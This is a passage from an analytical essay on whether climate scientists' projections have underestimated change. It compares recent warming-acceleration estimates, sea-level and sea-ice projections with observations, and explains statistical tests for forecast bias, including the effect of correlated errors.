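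PIK's *Significant acceleration of global warming since 2015* (2026) summarises the best-known result, a warming rate of about 0.35 °C per decade since 2015, compared with just under 0.2 from 1970 to 2015. The recent figure depends on the shape of the line fitted to the temperature data. A line with a bend gives 0.34 to 0.36 in four of the five records and 0.42 in the fifth, but a steadily curving line gives only 0.25 to 0.29. Foster and Rahmstorf prefer the bend because it agrees better with simple trends over successive ten-year periods. Their evidence that warming has sped up is stronger than their evidence for a rate of 0.35.

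### Objections and rival estimates

In *How robust is our accelerometer?*, Nathan Lenssen (2026) considers the methods generally sound. His main statistical objection is that the tests treat the adjusted temperatures as exact. Nobody knows precisely how much El Niño warmed 2023 and 2024, and Foster and Rahmstorf accept that some of its effect may remain in their data.

He also emphasises that there is no detectable acceleration in the unadjusted temperatures, although this doesn't prove that warming has been steady. In 2024 Claudie Beaulieu and colleagues looked for a recent change in the warming rate in the unadjusted record and found none. Hausfather points out that their method could have detected a change after 2010 only if the rate had risen by about 85%. It would probably have missed an increase of about 40%, from 0.19 to 0.27 °C per decade.

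Newer data have brought the unadjusted record close to showing a statistically significant acceleration in warming. Hausfather (2026), in *How not to detect warming acceleration*, ran the bend test on the average of six datasets up to 2025 and got a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The p-values for individual datasets ranged from 0.02 to 0.13, so a researcher could report a significant acceleration using only the US agency NOAA's record, but not using only the Japanese record.

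His article responded to a paper by Jin and Pu that reported a significant doubling of the warming rate. Sinclair (2026), in *Big if True*, quotes their figures of 0.40 °C per decade for 2011–2025 and 0.20 for 1971–2025. He also recalls the climate scientist Andrew Dessler saying it would take perhaps 30 years of data to be sure of an acceleration.

Hausfather agrees with Jin and Pu that warming has accelerated, but he found two faults in their test. They fitted separate lines to the earlier and later years, and the later line is steeper because it starts 0.11 °C below the end of the earlier one. Joining the lines reduces the recent rate to 0.32 °C per decade. Jin and Pu also tried every dividing year from 1980 to 2015 and chose one with an especially large contrast, apparently without adjusting their significance test for the number of years they had tried.

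To see how much this mattered, Hausfather generated 5,000 artificial records with steady warming of 0.20 °C per decade and realistic noise. The same procedure found a significant acceleration in 22–34% of them, whereas a proper test should find one in at most 5%. Rahmstorf, Foster and another colleague had warned about both faults in 2017, when researchers were making the same mistakes to argue that warming had slowed.

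*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, June 2026) avoids some of these problems by estimating human-caused warming separately. It combines three methods that use observed temperatures together with forcing estimates or model simulations. The estimated rate of human-caused warming for 2016–2025 is 0.27 °C per decade, with a likely range of 0.2 to 0.4. Hansen's team also gets 0.27 for the years after 2010, according to Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015 study says*.

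| What the figure measures | Years | °C per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Observed warming, separate line (Jin and Pu) | 2011–2025 | 0.40 |
| Observed warming, joined line (Hausfather) | 2010–2025 | 0.32 |
| Adjusted warming, line with a bend (Foster and Rahmstorf) | from 2013–14 to 2024 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Adjusted warming, curving line (Foster and Rahmstorf) | end of record, 2024 | 0.25–0.29 |
| Observed warming (Forster and colleagues) | 2016–2025 | 0.30 |
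| Human-caused warming (Forster and colleagues) | 2016–2025 | 0.27 |
| Average of screened CMIP6 models (Lenssen) | 2013–2025 | 0.30 |

The observed warming rate is much less stable than the human-caused one. For 2010–2019, Forster and colleagues put observed warming at 0.37 °C per decade and human-caused warming at 0.26. When they moved the ten-year window forward by six years, the observed rate fell to 0.30 while the human-caused rate barely changed. Someone looking only at observed temperatures might have concluded that warming was slowing again.

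The last row of the table matters most for the charge that models are too conservative. Lenssen found that warming in the screened models also speeds up, from an average of 0.18 °C per decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30 in 2013–2025, so the models did project an acceleration. If the true recent rate is 0.35, the forecast error is 0.30 − 0.35 = −0.05 °C per decade, but if it is 0.27, the models warm slightly too fast.

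The IPCC's assessed projections are a little lower than those of the screened models. Hausfather puts them at about 0.24 °C per decade (range 0.17 to 0.34) under a scenario close to current policies. That is 0.03 °C per decade below the current estimate of human-caused warming, a small difference given the uncertainty in both figures.

### Cleaner air, clouds and chance

The leading explanation for the acceleration is cleaner air. Sulphur pollution forms particles that reflect sunlight and brighten clouds, so removing it uncovers warming that greenhouse gases had already caused. Foster and Rahmstorf cite an estimate that human forcing grew by 0.4 watts per square metre in 2000–2009 and by 0.6 in 2010–2019, mainly because aerosol cooling weakened. With a TCR of 1.8 °C and a forcing of 4 watts per square metre for doubled carbon dioxide, the expected warming rates are

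0.4 × (1.8 ÷ 4) = 0.18 °C per decade, and
0.6 × (1.8 ÷ 4) = 0.27 °C per decade.

These are close to the rate before the acceleration and to the current estimate of human-caused warming. The climate can therefore warm faster without being more sensitive than scientists thought. Forster and colleagues also use forcing estimates to calculate human-caused warming, so the agreement with their estimate is not fully independent evidence.

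If cleaner air is the explanation and an older scenario assumed too much pollution, the error is in the scenario. Lenssen notes that the scenarios' designers could not anticipate some changes, including limits on sulphur in shipping fuel and China's rapid cuts in pollution. The model would be wrong, however, if it used the right emissions but underestimated how much pollution particles cooled the planet.

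A true warming rate of 0.35 °C per decade would be harder to explain. With forcing growing by 0.6 watts per square metre per decade, the implied TCR would be

4 × 0.35 ÷ 0.6 = 2.3 °C,

just above the IPCC's likely range of 1.4 to 2.2. That would suggest that most models respond too weakly. However, if weakening aerosol cooling had made forcing grow by 0.78 instead of 0.6, the implied TCR would be back at 1.8. Uncertainty about aerosols makes it hard to tell these cases apart.

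Clouds are the most plausible source of a real model error. The Earth now absorbs more energy than it sends back to space. According to Forster and colleagues, this imbalance rose from 0.40 watts per square metre in 1976–1995 to 1.04 in 2006–2025, partly because of a decline in the low clouds that reflect sunlight. Hausfather says the imbalance has grown substantially faster than most models project. The exact growth is uncertain, since satellites show an increase of 0.44 watts per square metre per decade since 2001, while measurements of ocean warming imply 0.30.

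Low clouds may be declining because there are fewer pollution particles for their droplets to form on, because the climate is warmer, or because of natural fluctuations. If warming itself is removing clouds faster than models simulate, the planet sheds less extra heat per degree of warming than it does in the models. The models' climate sensitivity would then be too low, and so would their projections for the rest of the century. This would be a bias in the models, but scientists' caution need not be the cause, since clouds are among the hardest parts of the climate to simulate.

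The remaining explanation is chance. The 15 years from 2011 to 2025 began with a strong La Niña and ended soon after an El Niño, the reverse of the pattern that helped produce the slowdown. The sun also added a little warming. Forster and colleagues estimate that solar forcing was 0.12 watts per square metre higher in 2025 than in 2019, about as much as human forcing grows in two years at the recent rate. Hausfather thinks natural variability probably caused part of the warming of 0.4 °C per decade. That part should not count against the models, because they can simulate El Niños but can't predict which years they will happen in.

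### Choosing the years

People will be tempted to draw new trend lines in the next few years, because the El Niño that developed in 2026 has already broken records. In November, *State of the climate* (Hausfather, 2026) projected that 2026 would end about 1.52 °C above pre-industrial temperatures and 2027 would reach about 1.7 °C. On 30 November, *Global Temperatures Surpass 2 Degrees Above Pre-Industrial Levels for First Consecutive Week* (Baddour, 2026) reported the first full week above 2 °C.

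Human-caused warming was 1.37 °C in 2025. At 0.27 °C per decade, it would reach about 1.42 °C in 2027, which is about 0.28 °C below the temperature projected for that year. The earlier formula also works for the last year of a trend, except that a warm last year raises the trend. The extra 0.28 °C alone would add about 0.07 °C per decade to a trend for 2013–2027, but only 0.005 °C per decade to one for 1970–2027. A fair comparison would have to remove the effect of El Niño or wait for cooler years to follow.

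Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by fixing the start and end dates before they look at the temperatures. One defensible start is the first year after a model's historical forcing ends, because that date depends on how the model was built and not on how warm the year was. Researchers can instead show the results for every possible choice. Hausfather's comparison does this for start years from 1970 to 2011, but all his trends end in 2025. The blogger Nick Stokes has also varied the end year, which makes the results harder to read but makes it harder to hide a convenient choice. For the CMIP7 models, researchers could publish their chosen dates now, before anyone knows whether the comparison will end in an El Niño or a La Niña.

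## How projections of sea level, ice and other changes turned out

The temperature record only weakly supports the idea that climate scientists are too cautious, so people who make this accusation rely more on sea level rise and the loss of Arctic ice. Early comparisons with observations found that projections had greatly underestimated both. Later comparisons were more favorable to the projections, especially for sea level.

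### The early scorecards

*Recent Climate Observations Compared to Projections* (Rahmstorf, Cazenave and colleagues, 2007) checked the IPCC's 2001 projections against measurements since 1990. Satellites recorded a sea-level rise of 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, whereas the IPCC's best estimate was less than 2. Sea level rose along the upper edge of the IPCC's range, which already included an allowance for uncertainty about land ice.

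Rahmstorf and colleagues warned that the record was short and that natural variability could explain much of the gap. They also noted that most of the rise came from seawater expanding as it warmed and from glaciers outside the polar regions. The ice sheets still contributed little, so the IPCC's trouble with ice-sheet models can explain only part of this early shortfall.

The Copenhagen Diagnosis, a 2009 review of the research since the IPCC's 2007 report, found a larger gap. Skeptical Science's *The physical realities of global warming* gives the figures for 1993–2008 as 3.4 millimetres a year observed and 1.9 projected, which puts the observed rate about 80% above the projection. For 1993–2011, Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave (2012), in *Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011*, reported 3.2 millimetres a year observed and 2.0 projected. The three findings are not independent,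 because they all compare the same satellite record with the same 2001 projection, with a few years added each time.

The satellite record also began when the ocean was still cool from the Pinatubo eruption, which favoured a steep trend because cooler water takes up less space. Fasullo, Nerem and Hamlington (2016), in *Is the detection of accelerated sea level rise imminent?*, found that the ocean regained this heat in the mid to late 1990s, which temporarily sped up the rise. The rebound therefore affected a large part of the record in comparisons that ended in 2006 or 2008.

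The rebound can't explain the whole gap. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave cite the IPCC's comparison for 1961–2003, in which modelled sea level rose by 1.2 millimetres a year and measured sea level by 1.8. That shortfall of 0.6 millimetres a year is half the size of the later one, even though the modellers used the measured loss from the ice sheets. This suggests that the models were too low before the satellites were launched, although the comparison tested a simulation of the past rather than a forecast.

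In 2008, Roger Pielke Jr. found that the IPCC's sea level projections had erred in both directions. Sea level had risen faster than two of the first three reports projected, but more slowly than the median projection from 1990, according to a summary by Brysse and colleagues quoted in *Erring on the side of least drama* (2014). Rahmstorf, posting on RealClimate as Stefan, objected in *Model-data-comparison, Lesson 2* (2008) that Pielke had drawn a single line for each report and left out the uncertainty, which is especially large for sea level. The 1990 scenario also included greenhouse gases but no aerosols, so actual conditions never matched it.

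Both objections matter when judging whether a projection failed. Finding the direction of an error, however, requires a central estimate, which Rahmstorf and colleagues themselves used when they compared 3.3 with "less than 2".

### A good total with a bad part

The IPCC's 1996 projection of sea-level rise now looks surprisingly accurate. The report's most likely estimate was a rise of almost 8 centimetres over the next 30 years, and the actual rise was about 9, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. But the report underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by more than 2 centimetres.

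The error in a total is the sum of the errors in its parts. In round numbers,

−1 cm (total) = −2 cm (ice sheets) + 1 cm (everything else).

The combined projections for seawater expansion, glaciers and water stored on land must therefore have been about 1 centimetre too high. Mitchell's 1970 temperature projection succeeded in a similar way.

Such errors may not keep cancelling. Suppose that over the next 30 years the ice-sheet shortfall doubles to 4 centimetres while the excess elsewhere stays at 1. The total error after 60 years is then −1 − 4 + 1 = −4 centimetres. Anyone who had checked only the total after 30 years would have seen an error of −1 centimetre and had little warning of the larger one.

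The match may also be slightly worse than it looks. *Sea Level Emulator Intercomparison Project (SLEIP) Phase 1*, by Nauels, Möller and colleagues, cites an average rise of 3.40 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2025. At that rate the sea rises about 10 centimetres in 30 years, which would make the shortfall about 2 centimetres instead of 1.

Gaps in knowledge are enough to explain the ice-sheet error. In 1996 scientists knew little about how warm ocean water could destabilise Antarctic ice from below, and they did not foresee how fast the Greenland ice sheet would flow into the sea.

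The 1996 projection averages about 2.6 millimetres a year over 30 years, while the 2001 projection was only about 2.0 for the years up to 2011. The two figures are hard to compare because the 30-year average includes later years, when the projected rise was probably faster. *The evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6* (Slangen, Palmer and colleagues, 2022) explains that the IPCC also changed its method in 2001, when it began to base its sea-level projections on global climate models. These differences make the lower 2001 figure hard to interpret, though a drop after 1996 would fit Neil Harris's suggestion that the attacks on Ben Santer made later authors more cautious.

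### The 2013 projections

In 2013 the IPCC included an estimate for the flow of the ice sheets in its sea level projections, which it had not done in 2007. The new projections have matched the measurements well so far. Wang, Church and colleagues (2021), in *Reconciling global mean and regional sea level change in projections and observations*, removed the estimated effects of El Niño and a slower Pacific cycle from the satellite data. They found a rise of 3.8 to 4.0 millimetres a year for 2007–2018, compared with 3.8 to 3.9 in the projections. The average at 177 tide gauges around the world was 3.6 millimetres a year, and the projections for the same places ranged from 3.7 to 4.0.

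Slangen and colleagues checked the individual contributions to sea level rise as well as the total. Those from Antarctica, Greenland and seawater expansion were all near the middle of their projected ranges. Glaciers added less water than the central projection and changes in water stored on land added more, so some errors still cancelled, but they were small.

In *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, Camargo, Malagón-Santos and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 2022 and to individual regions. After they filtered out natural variability, projections and observations agreed within the 90% interval over 96% of the ocean area they studied. Before filtering, the observed global average rise was 3.7 millimetres a year, slightly less than the 4.0 projected. The projections for water added to the ocean by melting ice and other transfers from land tended to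 be too high, the opposite of the error in the 1996 projections.

| IPCC report | Years compared | Projected rise (mm a year) | Observed rise (mm a year) | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 30 years from the mid-1990s | about 2.6 | about 3.0 | −0.4 |
| 2001 | 1993–2011 | 2.0 | 3.2 | −1.2 |
| 2013 | 2007–2018 | 3.8–3.9 | 3.8–4.0 | about 0 |
| 2013 | 2007–2022 | 4.0 | 3.7 | +0.3 |

The last two rows are an easier test than the first two. The projections start in 2007, but the IPCC published them in 2013, so it already knew how fast the sea had been rising. These rows also provide little evidence about the late century, when rapid ice loss would matter most. Wang and colleagues found that the observed rise is speeding up at about the rate projected under middle to high emissions, but the uncertainty is so large that the data fit the low-emissions scenario too.

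### The moving range for 2100

*Predicting future sea level rise* (Cook 2009) gives the IPCC's 2001 projection of sea level rise by 2100 as 20 to 70 centimetres. The 2007 range was 18 to 59 centimetres. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave noticed that the middle estimates from 2007 averaged 34 centimetres for the century, about what would happen if the sea kept rising at the rate satellites had already measured. The IPCC had projected that the rise would accelerate, but from a starting rate that was much too low.

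More recent measurements suggest that the sea will rise by more than the low end of that range. It rose by about 11 centimetres between 1993 and 2025. Nauels and colleagues put the rate since 2018 at 3.84 millimetres a year, and another 70 years at that rate would add 27 centimetres. Even without further acceleration, the total rise by 2095 would be 38 centimetres, which is the middle of the 2007 range.

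The IPCC has revised its projections of sea level in 2100 both up and down. Under the highest emissions, the central projection rose by about 10 centimetres between the 2013 report and a special report in 2019, then fell by 4 centimetres in 2021. Under low emissions, it fell in 2019 and rose in 2021. Stefan (2021), in *Sea level in the IPCC 6th assessment report (AR6)*, wrote that the 2021 projections had "been adjusted upwards again". If estimates keep moving the same way, scientists may be revising them too slowly, but these revisions were less one-sided than the quotation suggests.

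Part of the 2019 increase may have arisen because two of the Antarctic models behind it left out changes in snowfall, which should increase as the air warms and offset some of the ice loss. Unlike the 2007 omission, this one probably pushed the high-emissions projection up.

The bigger change was in how the IPCC treated the worst cases. In 2013 it decided not to use a survey of expert opinion on the ice sheets because it couldn't trace the experts' reasoning to physical evidence. It thought a collapse of Antarctic ice would add no more than several tenths of a metre this century. In 2021 it used a later survey, along with a model of collapsing ice cliffs, for a separate set of "low confidence" projections. It said it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, and 5 metres by 2150, under very high emissions.

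Rahmstorf complained on RealClimate in 2010 that the IPCC would never have published an implausibly high limit of 3 metres but "did not hesitate with the implausibly low 59 cm". The IPCC has since become willing to publish very alarming numbers, but it keeps them separate from its likely range. Some researchers still consider that range too low. ICCI's *IPCC Projections of 2100 Sea-level Rise May Be Too Conservative* describes a study that derived the link between temperature and sea level from records since 1850 and concluded that the rise could exceed the IPCC's maximum of 1.1 metres. That method assumes that ice will respond to future warming much as it has in the past.

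### Arctic sea ice

Arctic summer sea ice is the clearest early case of underestimation. In *Arctic sea ice decline* (2007), Julienne Stroeve and colleagues compared observed ice in September, the yearly minimum, with simulations from the models used for the IPCC's 2007 report. Between 1953 and 2006, the observed ice shrank by 7.8% per decade, compared with an average of 2.5% in the models. Few if any individual model runs lost ice as fast as observed.

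The ice then fell to a record low in September 2007. The Copenhagen Diagnosis put the area of summer melt in 2007–2009 at about 40% above the average projection (Scoop, *Joint Media Release by the Authors of The Copenhagen Diagnosis, 2009*, 2009). Because that period began with the record low, the comparison made the models' projected ice loss look especially slow.

The CMIP5 models came closer to the observed ice loss, although Stroeve and another team found in 2012 that most runs still lost ice too slowly. Many CMIP6 models match the observed loss, but few of them also produce the right amount of global warming. A model that warms too much can lose ice at the right speed even if it loses too little ice per degree of warming. Comparing ice loss per degree removes this problem, just as comparing warming per unit of forcing does for temperature.

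Arctic sea ice loss has slowed since the mid-2000s. Mark England and colleagues reported in 2025 that September ice area had shown no statistically significant decline since 2005. Climate models produce similar pauses about 20% of the time, even with high emissions. Some gloomier forecasts were badly wrong. The Cambridge physicist Peter Wadhams predicted in 2012 that the summer ice would be gone by 2015 or 2016.

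Natural variability can hide sea ice loss for 20 years, but it can also exaggerate it. It probably caused some of the rapid decline before 2007, so the gap that Stroeve measured overstates the models' error. The models probably still projected too slow a decline, because the gap goes back to 1953 and persisted, though smaller, in the next generation of models.

### Southern ice, carbon dioxide and heatwaves

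In the Antarctic, the models erred in the opposite direction. The IPCC's 2013 report found that Antarctic sea ice had expanded by 1.2 to 1.8% per decade between 1979 and 2012, while most models simulated a small decline. The ice has shrunk sharply since 2016, so the models would match observations better in a comparison made today.

The IPCC's 2001 projection of carbon dioxide was almost exactly right. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave found that the average concentration in 2011 was 390.5 parts per million, about 1.5 above the central projection. The 2007 scorecard had already attributed part of the projection's accuracy to luck, because errors in projected emissions and in carbon uptake by land and oceans cancelled each other out.

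Recent work has found that models also underestimated trends in extreme heat. Robert Vautard and colleagues reported in 2023 that the hottest days in western Europe had warmed by about 3.4 °C for each degree of global warming. Changes in the winds, which brought more air from the south, accounted for about 0.8 °C of this. None of the 170 model simulations they examined produced a wind effect that large.

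But summers in the central United States have warmed less than most models simulate. Researchers have good reason to study western Europe, where heat has killed tens of thousands of people, but they noticed it partly because the heat there was surprising. Among hundreds of regions, a few will by chance warm much faster than the models simulate.

### Choosing the variables afterwards

The same problem affects the choice of variables. In 2012 Scientific American reported a pattern of underestimation in carbon dioxide emissions, temperature, ice-sheet melt, Arctic sea ice and sea level. Yet Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave found that same year that temperature agreed well with the IPCC's projections. Pielke (2013) looked only at temperature and found the world warming about half as fast as the IPCC had predicted in 1990, and more slowly than it had projected in 1995, 2001 and 2007. Someone who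 read only the Scientific American article could have become sure that projections were too low, while a reader of only Pielke could have concluded the opposite.

Suppose scientists publish projections for 20 unrelated variables and have no bias at all. Each projection then has an even chance of being too low. If an evaluator names five variables in advance, the chance that all five turn out too low is

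(1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%.

An evaluator who looks for five underestimates among the 20 projections after the results are in will find them more than 99% of the time. If she picks the five largest underestimates, they will be too low by about 1.2 standard deviations of the errors on average. An evaluator looking for overestimates in the same 20 projections would be just as likely to find five, and they would be too high by just as much.

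Evaluators can also choose methods after they know the data. When the Potsdam Institute updated the 2007 scorecard with temperatures for 2010, it smoothed the temperatures over 15 years instead of 11. The institute's *Updated graphs of Rahmstorf et al. (Science 2007)* explains that this was necessary to get a roughly straight trend line from 1990. The reason is sensible and the institute disclosed the change, but fixing the method in advance would have removed any doubt about whether the data influenced the choice.

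In a blog discussion in January 2008, Pielke (2008) had similarly urged climate scientists to specify exactly which variables they were predicting, who was measuring them and where to look for the results. A few months later, in *The Consistent-With Chronicles*, he collected examples of scientists calling recent events "consistent with" their models. Such consistency is a weak test of a model unless the scientists have also specified which observations would be inconsistent with it.

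An evaluator could copy every numerical projection from the IPCC's summaries for policymakers, with its scenario, dates and range, and then choose the measurements and statistical method before calculating any errors. She would have to report the results for the whole list, including the unremarkable successes. She already has some idea how the projections in older reports turned out, but including every projection would leave her little room to use that knowledge to favor a conclusion. For the 2021 report, she could publish the list now and compare it with measurements as they become available.

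A researcher testing for a conservative bias has to decide which projections count as separate evidence. Faster warming melts more ice and raises the sea, so underestimates of all three may have a single cause. The researcher should also decide beforehand which direction of change is less alarming. That is easy for sea level but harder for rainfall, because too much or too little can ruin a harvest.

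The evaluator also needs a rule for missing numbers. The 2007 sea-level range would go on the list as published, with its caveat that it excluded rapid changes in ice flow. If she decided whether to count that omission as an error only after seeing how much ice was lost, she would bring back the problem the list was meant to solve.

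## Testing single-number projections for bias

An evaluator starts with projections selected without regard to their accuracy and subtracts the observed warming from each to get its error. She then tests whether the errors lean toward underestimates or just scatter around zero. The standard tests differ mainly in how much weight they give to large errors. All of them can give misleading results when the errors are correlated, as errors in projections of a single planet's climate are bound to be.

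### Three tests of the errors

The mean-error t-test compares the average error with how much that average would vary by chance. If n errors have an average of ē and a standard deviation of s, then

t = ē ÷ (s ÷ √n).

With 17 unbiased errors, t would fall below about −1.75 only 5% of the time. This test is one-sided because it counts only underestimates as evidence of bias. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969) used a t-test in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts* on business forecasts from 1953 to 1963. One set of 11 yearly forecasts of US national output averaged $447.3 billion, while actual output averaged $458.1 billion. The average error was −$10.8 billion, with a standard error of about $4.0 billion, so t was about −2.7. The one-sided threshold for 11 forecasts is −1.81, so chance is unlikely to explain the underestimate.

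The t-test assumes that the errors are independent and roughly normally distributed. A single large error can hide a consistent bias. Suppose nine projections are 10% too low and the tenth is 90% too high. The average error is then zero, and so is t.

The sign test ignores the size of the errors and counts how many are negative. If there is no bias, each independent projection has an even chance of being too low, so the probability that at least k of n are too low is

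P = [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] ÷ 2ⁿ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k projections from n. For nine out of ten, P = (10 + 1) ÷ 1,024, or about 1%. The outlier can no longer hide the bias. But the sign test treats an error of −1% like one of −80%, and this makes it weak when there are few projections.

As a compromise, the evaluator can use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. She ranks the errors by size, ignoring their signs and giving rank 1 to the smallest, then adds up the ranks of the negative errors. With no bias, the expected sum is n(n + 1) ÷ 4. In the example, the nine equal errors share ranks 1 to 9, so each gets rank 5 and their ranks add up to 45. The expected sum is 27.5, and the probability of a sum of 45 or more without bias is just under 5%.

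The Wilcoxon test assumes that unbiased errors are symmetric around zero. They are not symmetric if scientists honestly report the median of a belief distribution with a long upper tail. Given enough projections, the t-test and the Wilcoxon test would then detect a bias, while the sign test would not. The evaluator therefore has to decide in advance whether an unbiased scientist would report a mean or a median.

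### Regressing observations on projections

Mincer and Zarnowitz also proposed fitting a line through pairs of forecasts and outcomes:

observed = a + b × projected + residual.

If the projections are unbiased, the intercept a should be 0 and the slope b should be 1, and the evaluator tests both at once. The regression can distinguish between two ways of lowering estimates that produce the same average error. If scientists subtract 0.034 °C per decade from every estimate, a is 0.034 and b is 1, whereas if they lower every estimate by 17%, a is 0 and b is about 1.2.

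It also divides the mean squared error into three parts:

(average error)² + (1 − b)² × variance of the projections + variance of the residuals.

For the national output forecasts, the average error accounted for 39% of the total and the slope for 5%. The other 55% or so was scatter that no simple correction could remove. Mincer and Zarnowitz found that most of the forecasts they tested failed the joint test, mainly because forecasters had underestimated output and consumption.

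Global temperature is a poor subject for this regression. McKitrick gives the trends for Hansen's three 1988 scenarios and the IPCC's 1995 and 2001 projections:

| Projection | Projected (°C per decade) | Observed (°C per decade) |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen 1988, scenario A | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Hansen 1988, scenario B | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Hansen 1988, scenario C | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| IPCC 1995 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
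| IPCC 2001 | 0.167 | 0.17 |

The average error is only +0.007, but the fitted line has an intercept of 0.18 and a slope of 0.06, and an ordinary significance test would firmly reject a slope of 1. Observed warming hardly differed between these periods, so it couldn't vary with the projections. Hansen's scenarios also describe three different futures, at most one of which could happen.

Failing the joint test for an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 doesn't prove that projections are too high or too low on average. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) cites Holden and Peel's argument that these conditions are sufficient for unbiasedness. They aren't necessary, because the average error is zero whenever the line passes through the point where the average projection equals the average observation. The regression would be more useful for regions that warmed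 by very different amounts. The evaluator should also use warming rates instead of yearly temperatures, because any two rising series will be highly correlated even if one rises much faster than the other.

### The signs of all 17 temperature errors

Of the 17 temperature projections that Hausfather and colleagues scored, seven were inconsistent with observations, four too warm and three too cool. If each of the seven had an even chance of being too cool, three or more would be too cool 77% of the time. That gives no sign of underestimation, but the test is very weak. All seven would have to be too cool for the result to be significant at the 5% level, because six or more would be too cool by chance 6% of the time.

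Whether each of the 17 projections was too high or too low is better evidence about bias than whether it was consistent with observations. A small bias can make nearly all the projections too low and still leave every one consistent with observations.

With 17 independent projections, at least 13 would have to be too low for significance at the 5% level. Thirteen or more would be too low by chance 2.5% of the time, and 12 or more 7% of the time. If a forecaster has a 70% chance of being too low each time, the test's statistical power, or probability of detecting her bias, is only about 39%. A forecaster who publishes the 25th percentile of her beliefs, as in the earlier example with c = 3, would be too low 75% of the time, and the test would detect her bias 57% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting bias in the forecaster who is too low 70% of the time would require nearly 40 independent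 projections.

Hausfather and Drake (2019) put the study's data and code online, so anyone can calculate the 17 errors exactly. Published comparisons already show the direction of 14 of them. Besides the four projections that were clearly too warm, the IPCC's 1990 projection was too high. Manabe's was also slightly too high, at 0.57 °C by 2000 compared with 0.54 °C observed, according to The Why Axis' *A Nobel Prize winning prediction*. *How well have climate models projected global warming?* (Hausfather 2017) compares Sawyer's 0.6 °C with 0.51 to 0.56 °C observed. In *Lessons from Past Climate Predictions*, dana1981 (2011) calculated that Broecker's projection for 2010 was a little under 0.2 °C too warm, even after an adjustment for actual carbon dioxide.

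Besides the three projections that were clearly too cool, the IPCC's 1995 projection was too low, and its 2001 projection was slightly too low. Hansen's 1981 projection was still too low when RealClimate's *Update day 2020* (2020) added 2019 temperatures.

The table estimates the size of each error as 1 minus the skill score. This exaggerates small errors, because the score is a median over many possible versions of the observed warming. The IPCC's 2001 projection was almost exactly right but has an error of 19% by this method.

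| Projection | Approximate error | Rank by size |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen 1981, scenario 1 | −7% | 1 |
| Mitchell 1970 | 9%, direction unsettled | 2 |
| Broecker 1975 | +15% | 3 |
| Manabe 1970 | +16% | 4 |
| Sawyer 1972 | +17% | 5 |
| IPCC 2001 | −19% | 6 |
| Benson 1970 | 22%, direction unsettled | 7 |
| Hansen 1981, scenario 2a | −23% | 8 |
| Schneider and Thompson 1981 | +24% | 9 |
| IPCC 1995 | −27% | 10 |
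| Manabe and Stouffer 1993 | 29%, direction unsettled | 11 |
| Nordhaus 1977 | +33% | 12 |
| Hansen 1988, scenario C | −34% | 13 |
| IPCC 1990 | +37% | 14 |
| Hansen 1988, scenario B | +52% | 15 |
| Hansen 1988, scenario A | +62% | 16 |
| Rasool and Schneider 1971 | −81% | 17 |

None of the three tests shows any sign that the projections underestimated warming. Six projections were too cool, or nine if all three unsettled ones were, and nine or more would be too cool by chance half the time. The average error is between +0.3% and +7%, which gives a t between 0.03 and 0.85, whereas a conservative bias would make both negative. The ranks of the negative errors add up to between 55 and 75. Without bias, the expected sum is 76.5, and a significant result would need at least 112.

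Comparing air temperatures with water temperatures makes projections look about 7% too warm, so some of the narrow overestimates may be underestimates. A 7% reduction lowers Manabe's projection from 0.57 °C to 0.53 °C, just below the observed warming, and Sawyer's from 0.60 °C to 0.56 °C. If both count as too cool, the maximum number of underestimates rises from nine to 11, still short of 13. The average error would then be between about −7% and zero.

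Comparing warming per unit of forcing gives a similar result. At least seven projections responded too strongly: those of Manabe (1970), Mitchell, Benson, Broecker and Nordhaus, and Hansen's scenarios B and C. At most ten can have responded too weakly, and even without a bias, ten or more would do so 31% of the time. The average skill score is 0.69 with or without the correction for forcing, so the errors are about as scattered as before and the test is no more sensitive.

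### Why 17 projections may be worth two

These calculations treat the 17 errors as independent, but they are not. Two come from Hansen's 1981 paper and three from his 1988 paper. Others share physical assumptions. In McKitrick's list, Manabe's and Mitchell's 1970 projections both use a sensitivity of 2.3 °C from a 1967 model, and Benson, Sawyer and Broecker all use 2.4 °C. The IPCC used 2.5 °C in both 1990 and 1995. Hausfather attributes the low 1995 projection partly to that sensitivity and partly to an estimate of 4.37 watts per square metre for the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, instead of the later 3.7.

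The periods of the IPCC's 1990 projection and Manabe and Stouffer's 1993 one also overlap by 25 years. McKitrick cites evidence that a slow natural swing added to global warming from the late 1970s to 2008. If so, the swing makes every projection for those years look lower compared with observations.

Suppose each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, and each error has a variance of σ². The variance of their average is then

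σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] ÷ n.

With independent errors it would be σ² ÷ n. The correlated errors therefore carry as much information about the average as a smaller number of independent ones, the effective sample size:

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Seventeen projections with a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 have an effective sample size of 17 ÷ 9, or about 1.9. Collecting more projections hardly helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is 2 here. With 100 projections, it would be about 1.98.

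Correlated errors also lie closer together than independent ones, so their scatter makes the average look more precise than it is. To allow for both effects, the evaluator multiplies the usual standard error by

√([1 + (n − 1)ρ] ÷ [1 − ρ]).

The 17 errors in the table have a standard deviation of about 36%, so the usual formula gives a standard error of 8.8% for their mean. A one-sided 5% test has an 80% chance of detecting a bias of about 2.49 standard errors (1.645 + 0.84).

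| Correlation between errors | Effective sample size | Smallest bias with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 6.5 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 93% |

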